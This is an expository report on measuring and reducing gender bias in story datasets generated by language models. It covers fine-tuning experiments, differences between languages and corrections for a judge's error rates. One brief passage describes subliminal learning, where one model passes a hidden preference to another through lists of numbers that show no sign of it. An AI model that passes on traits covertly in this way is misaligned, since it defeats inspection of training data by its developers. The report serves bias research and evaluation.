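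(8 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.6) / 18 ≈ −0.07

even though four out of five people in the news were women.

Kazemi and colleagues found an even sharper contrast for individual roles. The models' answers about who usually works as a cook implied that 16% of cooks are men. When the same models wrote scripts and other media about a cook, 79% of the cooks were men.

Prompt rewriting can correct such imbalances, but only in the kind of text it covers. A developer who needs stories, news items and dialogues has to set the numbers of women and men separately for each. Neither changing the screening model nor testing the generator with direct questions about gender would help.

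### Corrections that overshoot

Language models can write about too many men or too many women, depending on the model and the kind of text. Developers often assume that the excess will be men.

| Source | Type of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masoudian and colleagues | Children's stories in English by GPT-4o, no trait requested | 72% of gendered words were male |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Scripts and other media about 22 roles, in English and four local languages | 66% of characters were male |
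| Feng and colleagues | Stories about 18 occupations, in French | Men led by more than 40 percentage points |
| Feng and colleagues | News items about 18 occupations, in English | Women led by more than 60 percentage points |
| Shieh and colleagues | Everyday scenes in English by 2023 models | Women slightly over-represented compared with the US census |

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Masoudian and colleagues counted words, while the others counted characters. Earlier studies reported too many women, and Kazemi and colleagues think their result differs partly because they specified a role, a nationality and a language, and partly because some studies infer gender from names and others from pronouns.

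Efforts to correct an older bias may also have gone too far. Finkley and colleagues describe an earlier study by Spillner, which found too many women in ChatGPT's stories, even in some fields where most workers are men. They suggest that attempts to avoid bias may be the reason. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the developer trained the model to do.

A model's training text can push it towards women or towards men. Of the eight models that Kazemi and colleagues tested, only UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, put more women into its scripts than its own answers implied. Its developers had trained it on conversations that came mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. A Nigerian model with the same underlying design shifted strongly towards men.

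Instructions can directly cause overshooting. Kazemi and colleagues repeated their requests with an added instruction to provide "diverse and balanced representation across genders", to avoid defaulting to a male protagonist, or to match the real demographics of the role in that country. Each of the first two instructions produced too many women in every model except UlizaLlama3.

Asking for balance also changed which roles went to women. GPT-5.1's choices had a correlation of 0.45 with local people's survey answers about who does each job or task, but this fell to −0.22 when the prompt asked for balance. Adding the same share of women to every role would have left the correlation unchanged. Asking for realism avoided the excess of women but didn't reliably bring any model closer to the survey answers. The researchers didn't test an irrelevant instruction as a control, so some of the change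 may come from adding any instruction at all.

The developer can fix this by specifying each character's gender in the prompt, which sets the totals directly instead of relying on the generator to balance them. Asking more firmly for balance could easily make the imbalance worse. A screening model can detect an overshoot, but discarding the surplus stories is wasteful.

Stories can include equal numbers of women and men but still give them different roles. In the 2023 stories from Shieh and colleagues, women were generally more likely to be the star student than the struggling one, but at work they were more likely to be the person who needed help. A developer who corrected only the overall number of women would miss both patterns, so the rewritten prompts also have to balance gender within each role.

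### Differences between languages

A correction that works in English may fail in another language, because a model's associations can change with the language of the prompt. The male shift that Kazemi and colleagues measured was clear in Yoruba and absent in Hausa. Both sets of prompts were about people in Nigeria, so the difference can't be due to the country.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, tested six models' personality judgements in four languages. They told the models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked for ratings on a standard 100-item personality questionnaire. In each language, each model rated a woman 400 times and a man 400 times.

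The table shows the results for emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Each figure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average ratings of women and men divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Higher values mean the model rated women as more emotional.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
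| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| People rating themselves | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The human figures come from the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong. Changing from English to Korean made the stereotype stronger in Claude and weaker in GPT-5.2, so a developer can't apply the same adjustment for Korean to every model. The values for the three models built mainly for East Asian languages were often close to zero and never above 0.54.

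Comparing the models with people is harder because the people rated their own personalities, while the models rated an imaginary candidate about whom they knew almost nothing. Cohen's *d* also depends on the spread of the ratings. If 400 answers from one model vary less than those of 400 people, as they may, the same difference in average ratings would give the model a higher *d*. Claude's 2.04 in Korean is five times the human figure, but Claude doesn't necessarily exaggerate a real difference fivefold.

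The language also affected which statements the models linked to women. Choi and colleagues ranked the questionnaire items by how differently a model rated women and men. The average correlation between rankings in different languages was only 0.436. A screening prompt with examples of English stereotypes may therefore target the wrong ones in Korean text.

Some patterns vary less. Pauli and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write persuasive messages in 16 languages, and the differences between messages to women and messages to men mostly went in the same direction across all 16. The size of the differences still varied, and the gap in Chinese was larger than in any other language except English.

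For a dataset in several languages, the developer should rewrite the prompts separately in each language and check the output in each. Better screening would help more with this problem than with the others, provided that speakers of each language supply the examples and label the stories used to test the screen. Translating an English prompt and assuming it will have the same effect in another language is the approach with the least support.

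### People whom two-gender lists leave out

The DR score doesn't count non-binary people, so a dataset of 5,000 stories about women and 5,000 about men gets a perfect score even if it includes no non-binary people. Swapping "he" and "she" can't add any.

Language models seldom write about non-binary people unless the prompt asks for them. In the 500,000 texts from Shieh and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of the characters in the neutral scenes had non-binary pronouns, except in ChatGPT 3.5's scenes about students, where 3.9% did. Overall, non-binary characters appeared about a tenth as often as census figures suggest. These models date from 2023, so current ones may do better or worse.

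Ordinary prompt rewriting could even lower the number of non-binary characters. At 0.5%, a dataset of 10,000 stories has 50 of them, all from prompts that left the gender open. If the developer replaces every such prompt with one about a woman or a man, those 50 will probably disappear, even though the DR score would improve.

Counting non-binary characters is also harder than counting women and men, because "they" is ambiguous. Shieh and colleagues found that existing models did this poorly. After they trained ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 texts they had labelled by hand, it found 97% of the gender references in a test set. That figure covers all genders together, so the model's accuracy for non-binary characters alone could be lower.

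Unlike a gap in how characters are portrayed, the absence of non-binary characters has a simple remedy, which is to ask for them explicitly in the prompts. Better screening can't add these characters, because a screen only removes stories.

Adding more stories about non-binary characters won't guarantee that they are portrayed fairly. The few non-binary characters that Shieh and colleagues found mostly had names common among white Americans. They also tended to be the person who needed help, although there were too few of them to be sure of this second pattern. The added prompts should therefore vary the characters' names and give them the same range of roles as everyone else.

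## Does cleaner training text produce a less biased model?

Cleaning training text can change how a model writes about women and men, but it doesn't reliably make the model less biased. In the best-controlled experiment, models usually scored better on standard bias tests after training on cleaned text. In most comparisons, however, they scored better still after training on the uncleaned version of the same text.

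That experiment used human-written text. Most studies of generated text have trained models on uncleaned text, so they are better evidence of the harm from biased text than of the benefit of cleaning it.

### The same text without the cleaning

Görge and colleagues tested the cleaned versions of the Small Heap on three open models: Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last number in each name is how many billion parameters (values adjusted during training) the model has. They fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further on a fairly small dataset, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

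A lower bias score after training on cleaned text doesn't show that the cleaning was responsible, because training on any new text changes a model. Many earlier studies only compared each model before and after training. Han and colleagues, for example, reported that training on sentences from ChatGPT lowered the average bias score of a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters by 8.2%. They compared that model only with the original, so some or all of the change might have come from the extra training itself.

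Görge and colleagues therefore also trained each model on uncleaned Small Heap text as a same-data control. They used only sentences with gendered words, and about as much text as in the cleaned versions, so a difference in size couldn't explain the results.

The researchers ran six tests. HellaSwag measures general ability by having a model choose a sensible ending for a passage. RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to matched sentences about different groups, and HONEST checks the model's completions for hurtful words. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. BBQ uses questions that the text doesn't answer to test whether the model gives a stereotyped answer. The researchers created the sixth test themselves, and it concerned the gender of people in 20 jobs.

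The table shows the four existing bias tests for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The cleaned text is the version with careful swapping.

| Test | Ideal score | Original model | After uncleaned text | After cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | as low as possible | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |

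Training on the cleaned text improved every score compared with the original model, but training on the uncleaned text, the control, produced nearly all of the same improvement. On RedditBias, the cleaned text improved the score by 3.20 and the uncleaned text by 3.59. The uncleaned text also did better on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. The cleaned text did better only on HONEST, where the uncleaned text produced 88% of the improvement.

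The results for the smaller models were similar. Three models and four bias tests make 12 comparisons. The models trained on carefully cleaned text beat the originals in nine, but beat the controls in only four. The versions with plain swapping and with Bartl and Leavy's neutral wording also beat the controls in four. If cleaning made no difference, the cleaned versions would be expected to beat the controls in about six, so these tests provide no evidence that it helped.

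These results aren't good evidence that cleaning the text did harm, either. Görge and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training with another seed. The CrowS-Pairs scores are all multiples of 1/320, apart from rounding, which suggests that the test had 320 sentence pairs. If so, the control's lead over the cleaned version in the table is just seven pairs.

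Fine-tuning may also lower a bias score by making a model worse at language. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 60.0% to 53.6% after fine-tuning on the uncleaned text and to 54.6% after fine-tuning on the cleaned text. If a model gets worse at distinguishing the more natural of two sentences, its preference for the stereotyped one may also weaken. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-0.6B's scores on RedditBias and CrowS-Pairs improved slightly with the uncleaned text even though the model lost no accuracy on HellaSwag.

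Görge and colleagues suggest that their dataset may have been too small to have much effect. It had 18.7 million tokens, far fewer than the models had already been trained on. Deleting a stereotype from the dataset does not by itself remove the same stereotype from a model that learned it in earlier training.

### Women in nearly every job

In the sixth test, cleaning had a clear effect, though not entirely the intended one. Each model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." 100 times for each of 20 jobs, half stereotypically female and half male. Görge and colleagues published DR scores and the direction of each imbalance, which the table converts into the female share of the gendered words.

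| Model and jobs | Original model | Uncleaned text | Plain swapping | Careful swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, stereotypically female jobs | 78% | 85% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, stereotypically male jobs | 36% | 29% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, stereotypically female jobs | 73% | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, stereotypically male jobs | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stereotypically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
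| Llama 3.1 8B, stereotypically male jobs | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

After careful swapping, the two Llama models gave stereotypically male jobs to women about half the time, compared with about a fifth for the controls. But the share of women also rose in stereotypically female jobs, where it was already above an even split, and reached 95% in the smallest model.

Görge and colleagues describe this overcorrection as minimal in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share rose from 71% in the original model to 74%. But the control's share was only 60%, and most of the overcorrection would have gone unnoticed without that comparison. The control therefore matters for measuring side effects as well as benefits.

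The link between job and gender did get weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two kinds of job was 40 percentage points in the control and 27 after careful swapping. It also shrank in the other two models. Cleaning therefore made the models rely less on the stereotype and choose women more often whatever the job.

The direction of the swaps probably explains the second effect. The pipeline only changed male words to female ones, because the corpus had too few women. The training text therefore gained female engineers but no additional male nurses. A developer who generates text can avoid this by asking for male nurses as often as female engineers. That should help, but it still needs to be tested against a model trained on the same kind of generated text without rewriting or screening.

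### When a model learns from biased text it wrote itself

Li and colleagues tested the reverse, adding biased text to a balanced dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,600 professional biographies from six occupations. In the comparison version of the dataset, people had written all the biographies, and half were about women. In the other versions, the model itself had written 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them.

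They used several kinds of prompt to produce different biases. The simplest asked for a biography of, say, a nurse and mentioned no gender. Another specified the gender, much as a rewritten prompt does. A third kind described a man and a woman in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one".

They then gave each trained model three tasks:

- **Recognising occupations.** The model read 1,800 real biographies, half of them about women, and identified each person's profession.
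- **Recommending salaries.** It suggested a salary for people in each profession on the basis of their biographies, with equal numbers of women and men.
- **Hiring.** It chose one of eight names, a woman's and a man's from each of four cultures, after reading that all the candidates had similar qualifications.

With every kind of prompt and every share of generated text, the model became more accurate about men's occupations and less accurate about women's. The prompts that compared two people had the worst effect. Recommended salaries rose for both genders, but they rose more for men with all but one kind of prompt. In the hiring task, Spanish men gained more than Spanish women, while candidates of either gender with Arabic names nearly always did worse than before.

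The simplest prompt produced the largest disparities in hiring, although nobody had designed it to be biased. Li and colleagues found that the biographies written from this prompt described more women than men in five of the six professions, including software engineering. The model trained on these biographies still became less accurate about women.

The prompt that specified a gender also widened the accuracy gap, so prompt rewriting alone may not be enough. But the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from gender bias, because generated biographies also differ from human ones in other ways and the study didn't test generated text that had been balanced and screened. Developers would need that test to know whether cleaning helps.

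The damage grew when the researchers repeated the process, each time mixing new human biographies with an equal amount of generated text. Accuracy eventually fell for men as well as women. Men's recommended salaries kept rising while women's fell.

The models changed in different directions. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters behaved like Llama, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters favoured women instead, as did GPT-4o-mini in a larger experiment with 89,600 biographies, half of them generated. GPT-4o-mini's recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and it hired fewer men with every kind of prompt.

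Li and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini's earlier training to avoid bias may have made it favour historically under-represented groups. Whatever the cause, biased text won't necessarily harm women in every model, so a correction that helps one model could make another worse.

### Remedies during training

Li and colleagues also tried three ways of limiting the damage without removing the biased text. The first put a warning before each generated text to say that it might contain bias. The second masked names and replaced gendered words with neutral ones. The third added a penalty to the training process when the generated texts differed too much, on average, from the human ones:

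penalty = (average representation of human texts − average representation of generated texts)²

A text's representation is the list of numbers the model computes for it. The penalty is zero when the average representations of the generated and human texts are the same. The penalty has no term for gender, so it can help only if the harmful bias is one of the differences between the two sets of texts.

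| Remedy | Accuracy on women's occupations | Salary and hiring recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Best overall | Helped with salaries for some kinds of prompt, but with hiring only slightly and at the lowest share of generated text |
| Masking | Helped least | Weakest, especially with a lot of generated text |
| Penalty | Helped most with strong, explicit comparisons | Best overall, but less dependable when half the text was generated |

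All three methods reduced the loss of accuracy on women's occupations, but none worked well everywhere. In GPT-4o-mini, which was biased against men, warnings and masking raised men's recommended salaries in nearly every case, but a gap between women and men remained after masking.

Some of this success may be due to chance. The researchers tested the remedies mainly on the kinds of bias that had done the most harm. When researchers repeat an experiment, some of the worst results usually improve even if the remedy does nothing.

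Masking is the remedy closest to removing gendered words from a dataset. Its weak results fit what happens when developers delete gender clues from stories and the rest of the text still differs. The penalty did better on salaries and hiring because it could act on those other differences. But a penalty that uses human text as its standard also preserves any bias in that text, so it makes most sense when the human part of the dataset is already balanced, as it was here.

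### Retraining a model on its own biographies

Bias can also grow while the usual measure of progress improves. Proskurina and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, for five rounds on biographies it had written.

Their main measure, the equal-opportunity gap, combines the differences in accuracy between men and women across 28 occupations:

gap = √( (1/28) × Σ (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)² )

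Squaring stops a bias against women in one occupation from cancelling out a bias against men in another. It also gives large differences extra weight.

When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 percentage points. Two occupations, attorney and nurse, accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared differences behind this gap. The test paired attorney with paralegal, and by the fifth round the model correctly identified male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female attorneys, whom it mistook for paralegals. The test paired nurse with physician, and the model correctly identified female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, many of whom it mistook for physicians.

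Over the same five rounds, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55. But the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, most of which the previous version of the model had written. The drop probably means that this text had become easier to predict. It doesn't show that the model had become better at understanding real biographies.

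The study also has a control for the effect of repeated training, in which the model kept training on the same human biographies. The table compares this control with the main experiment after four further rounds of training.

| | Before the further rounds | After four rounds on human text | After four rounds on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity gap | 13.18 | 12.57 | 20.37 |
| Score on MMLU | 42.1% | 34.6% | 33.8% |

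The MMLU score fell by nearly the same amount in both cases, so most of that decline came from training repeatedly on a narrow set of biographies. The gap grew only when the model trained on its own text. This is good evidence that the generated text made this model treat women and men less equally, at least when it continued real openings. When the prompt contained example biographies instead, the gap ended close to where it began.

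In the model that continued real openings, the equal-opportunity gap grew, but the preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, slightly closer to the ideal of 50%. A developer who used only CrowS-Pairs would have thought the model was becoming a little fairer.

### What word counts say about a model

An even balance of female and male words in training text is poor evidence that a model trained on it will be balanced. The clearest example comes from OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, researchers asked four of these copies for stories about people in 15 occupations. For half the stories, 9,600 in all, the prompts did not specify the person's gender.

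The base model had trained only on a large general collection of text. Three more stages followed: fine-tuning on example conversations, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and practising tasks whose answers a program can check. The table shows how the odds of a female character changed, where the odds are the probability that the character is female divided by the probability that the character is male. The last column illustrates this for an occupation in which the base model would make half the characters women.

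| Model after | Odds of a female character, compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women, if the base model's was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of answers | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Practising checkable tasks | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

The fine-tuning conversations contained 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. That gives a DR score of about 0.019, close to perfect balance. If the model's characters had shifted only in line with that surplus, the odds of a female character would be 1.08 times as high, not 2.31.

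Gender counts by occupation don't explain the change either. Most of the people mentioned in the 15 occupations in the fine-tuning data were men. But the researchers labelled only the users' messages, and a model learns to write mainly from the answers, which might have contained more women.

Part of the jump could also come from the prompts. The base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to continue, while the later versions received a request. The prompts can't explain the rise from 2.31 to 3.14, because those versions had the same ones. But the confidence intervals overlap so much that this smaller rise may be chance. The researchers also didn't train a version of OLMo on different data to see what would change, so the study shows that the word count failed to predict the model's behaviour, but not what caused that behaviour.

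The added women also didn't remove the stereotypes. Across the four versions, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter. Counting "she" and "he" in the training data would not reveal another difference, which appeared when the prompt specified a gender. After the first fine-tuning stage, stories about men became much more varied in content (by 0.99 standard deviations), while stories about women became only slightly more varied (by 0.27).

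In the other experiments, too, the balance of men and women in the training text didn't predict how the text would change the model. Careful swapping left the Small Heap with about 42% female words, yet two of the three models trained on it used more female than male words even for stereotypically male jobs. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men and became less accurate about women after training on those biographies. In each case, the model already had associations from its earlier training, and the new text changed them.

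Reading the text more closely has limits too, because a model can pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave one copy of a model a preference for a particular animal, and a second copy acquired the same preference by training only on lists of numbers from the first. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to LoRA, one method of fine-tuning, so it may not occur in all training. Both experiments concern traits such as a love of cats or owls, and neither tests whether gender bias can spread this way.

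## How should the remaining bias be measured?

People should read a random sample of the stories that passed screening to estimate how many stereotypes remain in the dataset. A second language model can read every story, but the developer has to correct its count for its mistakes, and the correction fails if that model misses the same stories as the first screen. Imbalances and portrayal gaps need separate measures.

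### Choices to make before cleaning

The developer should choose the measures of bias and the reference to compare against, such as an even split, before cleaning the dataset. Otherwise, a developer who wants to publish a clean dataset has an incentive to keep trying measures until the dataset looks good. Pikuliak suspects that researchers often do the opposite and redesign their experiments until they find bias.

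Developers should test for remaining bias with at least one measure and one judge that had no role in the cleaning. Suppose a program rewrites prompts using a list of 142 word pairs, and the developer then counts the words on the same list. If "landlady" isn't on it, the program won't change the word and the count won't include it. A list compiled by someone else might include it.

Using more than one measure also helps, because two measures of the same thing can disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared the gender sentences in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which both test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. Across a group of older models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.325, weak enough that it could be due to chance. Most of StereoSet's sentences were about personality, while most of CrowS-Pairs' were about behaviour.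 After the researchers repaired faulty sentences and balanced the kinds of stereotype in each set, the correlation rose to 0.667.

The developer should also keep the uncleaned stories for comparison and record which prompt produced each story. The table lists four measures for patterns that a judge reading one story at a time would miss.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
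| Counts of characters by gender | Whether women or men are too rare, overall or in particular roles | How the stories describe them |
| Word associations | Which words go with one gender, including words nobody thought to check | Whether the difference comes from the plots or the portrayal |
| Matched pairs | What changes when only the gender in the prompt changes | Whether the dataset has enough women or men |
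| Guessing gender from masked text | Whether a consistent difference remains after the obvious words are gone | Whether that difference does any harm |

### Counting characters

The DR score counts gendered words, so developers also need to count the characters of each gender. When the prompt specified a character's gender, they only have to check that the story kept it. For stories from neutral prompts, they have to label each character's gender, and a program that assigns these labels makes mistakes.

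*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German text, identified each character's gender by counting gendered words and by using a small language model. If the two results differed, it labelled the text "unknown". In a check of 240 texts, the labels were right 95% of the time overall but only 77% of the time for "unknown". The labels were therefore least reliable for characters who seemed to have no clear gender, which is a problem for anyone counting non-binary characters.

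An easy way to test the gender labels is to run the labelling model on stories generated with a specified gender. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* did this with 9,600 stories. The model gave the specified gender for 90.5% of them, no gender for 4.0% and the other gender for 5.5%. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the stories rather than the labels, because the generator can fail to follow the prompt.

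If errors like these are equally common for women and men, they make a lopsided dataset look more balanced. For example, if 95% of the characters are men, the measured share would be about 90%.

### Words that go with one gender

Suppose "gentle" appears 300 times in a million words of stories about women and 150 times in a million words of stories about men. Its odds are twice as high in the stories about women. The natural logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds ratio, is 0.69. It would be zero if the word were equally common in both, and negative if it were more common in stories about men.

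Rare words cause trouble. If "lullaby" appears three times in the stories about women and never in those about men, the ratio is infinite. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), a study of messages that language models wrote for particular audiences, avoids this by adding 1 to each count and by grouping words into categories. For single words, a common solution is to add the word's count in a larger background corpus to both sides. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) uses this version for generated stories:

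δ = log [ (f₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − f₁ − a) ] − log [ (f₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − f₂ − a) ]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the word's counts in the stories about women and men, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in each set, a is the word's count in the background corpus, and A is the size of that corpus. The researchers used all their stories as the background. Dividing δ by its standard error, roughly √(1/(f₁ + a) + 1/(f₂ + a)), gives a z-score, which is higher when the evidence for a difference is stronger.

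| Word | Count, women | Count, men | Log-odds, plain | Log-odds, with background | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 300 | 150 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 4.1 |
| lullaby | 3 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 1.0 |

"Lullaby" still has the larger log-odds, but its z-score is low because three occurrences are weak evidence. The developer should therefore rank words by z-score and use the log-odds to measure the size of the difference.

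The z-scores are useful for ranking words but not as a strict test of significance. The background includes the stories being tested, so the calculation uses the same data twice. Words also cluster within stories, and a single story about a lullaby might use the word "lullaby" a dozen times. A better check is bootstrapping, which means resampling whole stories many times to see how much the result changes.

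With this measure, nobody has to guess the biased words in advance. In *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a dataset of generated stories in several languages, it identified words like "resourceful" and "adventurous" as male-associated for one model, and "loving" and "gentle" as female-associated.

But the measure doesn't separate differences in portrayal from differences in plot. "Ward" will be associated with women if most of the nurses are women, and "gentle" may describe a horse rather than a character. Comparing stories within one occupation reduces this problem, and reading the sentences in which the top 50 words appear reduces it further.

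### Differences between matched stories

With matched prompts, the developer can subtract one story's score from the other's in each pair. Suppose that in 400 pairs, the stories about men have three more agency words per 1,000 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 20/√400 = 1, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about one to five words. The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

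An average can also hide large differences that cancel out. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, gave language models real questions about education, jobs, money and health, in versions for women and for men. When they averaged over a whole topic, they found no significant difference in how much information each gender received. But for most individual questions the answers differed substantially, sometimes in favour of women and sometimes men.

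Some of that difference would appear between any two answers, because a generator seldom writes the same thing twice. The developer can measure this by generating two stories about Martin and two about Martina from prompts that are otherwise the same. If Martin's two stories differ from each other as much as they differ from Martina's, that pair shows no sign of a gender effect. Across the dataset, the developer should look at both the average difference, which shows the direction of any overall bias, and the average size of the differences, in which opposite differences don't cancel out.

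Combining several traits into one score can hide differences in the same way. When Choi and colleagues had the model Syn-Pro rate imaginary candidates in Japanese, its overall gender gap in emotionality was 0.54, close to the human gap of 0.47. Within that score, however, the gap in sentimentality was 0.63 for the model and 0.39 for people, and the gap in anxiety was 0.04 towards men for the model and 0.14 towards women for people.

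### Guessing gender from masked text

The developer can also repeat Feng and colleagues' test, in which a classifier guesses the characters' gender after the gendered words are removed. Stories from the same prompt should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the classifier can learn the plots instead.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested for remaining gender bias in German résumés. They combined 30 real job-seekers' profiles with 40 names, half of them female, and had each model write a résumé for every combination. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to predict gender. It was right for 82.5% of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% of those by Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. It could hardly tell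 résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names, with accuracies of 50.0% to 52.1%, so the test doesn't always find a difference.

Most of the information came from a handful of harmless words. All three models used "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann", which is grammatically male. The researchers had merged "Fachmann" and its female form "Fachfrau" into one label but kept "Fachkraft" separate, so the word choice still revealed the gender. Part of the high accuracy is therefore due to incomplete masking. The researchers also compared the résumés with standard lists of assertive and communal words and found no consistent pattern across the models.

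A high score in this test is therefore a reason to examine the words that produced it, since they may not reflect a stereotype. The text may still be unbalanced when the score is low, because a better classifier might succeed where a simple one failed.

The score should also be compared with what a classifier would get by always giving the more common answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, 69% of the letters were about men, so always answering "male" would have beaten the reported 63%. Llama 2 seems to have done almost exactly that after the researchers masked more words. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, but the average of its recall for women and for men fell to 50%, which is the result of giving every letter the same answer. Testing on equal numbers of women and men avoids this problem, because always giving the same answer would then be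 only 50% accurate.

### Correcting a judge's count

None of these measures counts the individual stories that contain a stereotype. A second judge can do that, but the share it flags isn't the true share. It misses some stereotyped stories and flags some harmless ones:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

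Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses it in the same form. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges in general.

In the worked example with 10,000 stories, 8,280 survived the first screen, and 360 of those (4.3%) were stereotyped. Suppose a new judge has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 288 of the 360 stereotyped stories and 396 of the 7,920 others, which makes 684 stories, or 8.26%. The corrected share is

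(0.0826 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3%, which is right. Without the correction, the developer would have reported nearly twice the true share.

When stereotypes are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the judge's real rate on these stories is 6% and the developer still uses 5%, the estimate rises to 5.6%. If the real rate is 4%, the estimate falls to 3.1%. The formula can give a negative estimate when the judge flags fewer stories than expected from its false-positive rate. The developer should then conclude that the judge can't measure a share that small, not that the dataset is clean.

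### When the new judge has the same blind spots

The correction works only if the judge's error rates on the surviving stories are the same as on the stories used to measure those rates. But one model has already failed to flag the surviving stories, and other models may also misjudge them more often.

Suppose the new judge catches 80% of stereotypes in ordinary text but only 40% of those among the survivors. It flags 144 stereotyped stories and 396 others, or 6.52%. The developer, who still believes that the recall is 80%, calculates

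(0.0652 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 0.020

and reports 2.0%, which is less than half the true share. Nothing about this number looks wrong. If the developer had used the original screen again, it would have flagged nothing, and the formula would have given −16.7%, which is at least absurd enough to notice.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

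Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence related to another, for example whether it contradicted it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", another kind of automatic grader.

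None of these tests involved gender bias, so they don't show how many stereotypes two judges would both miss. But they suggest that recall could realistically fall from 80% to about 40%.

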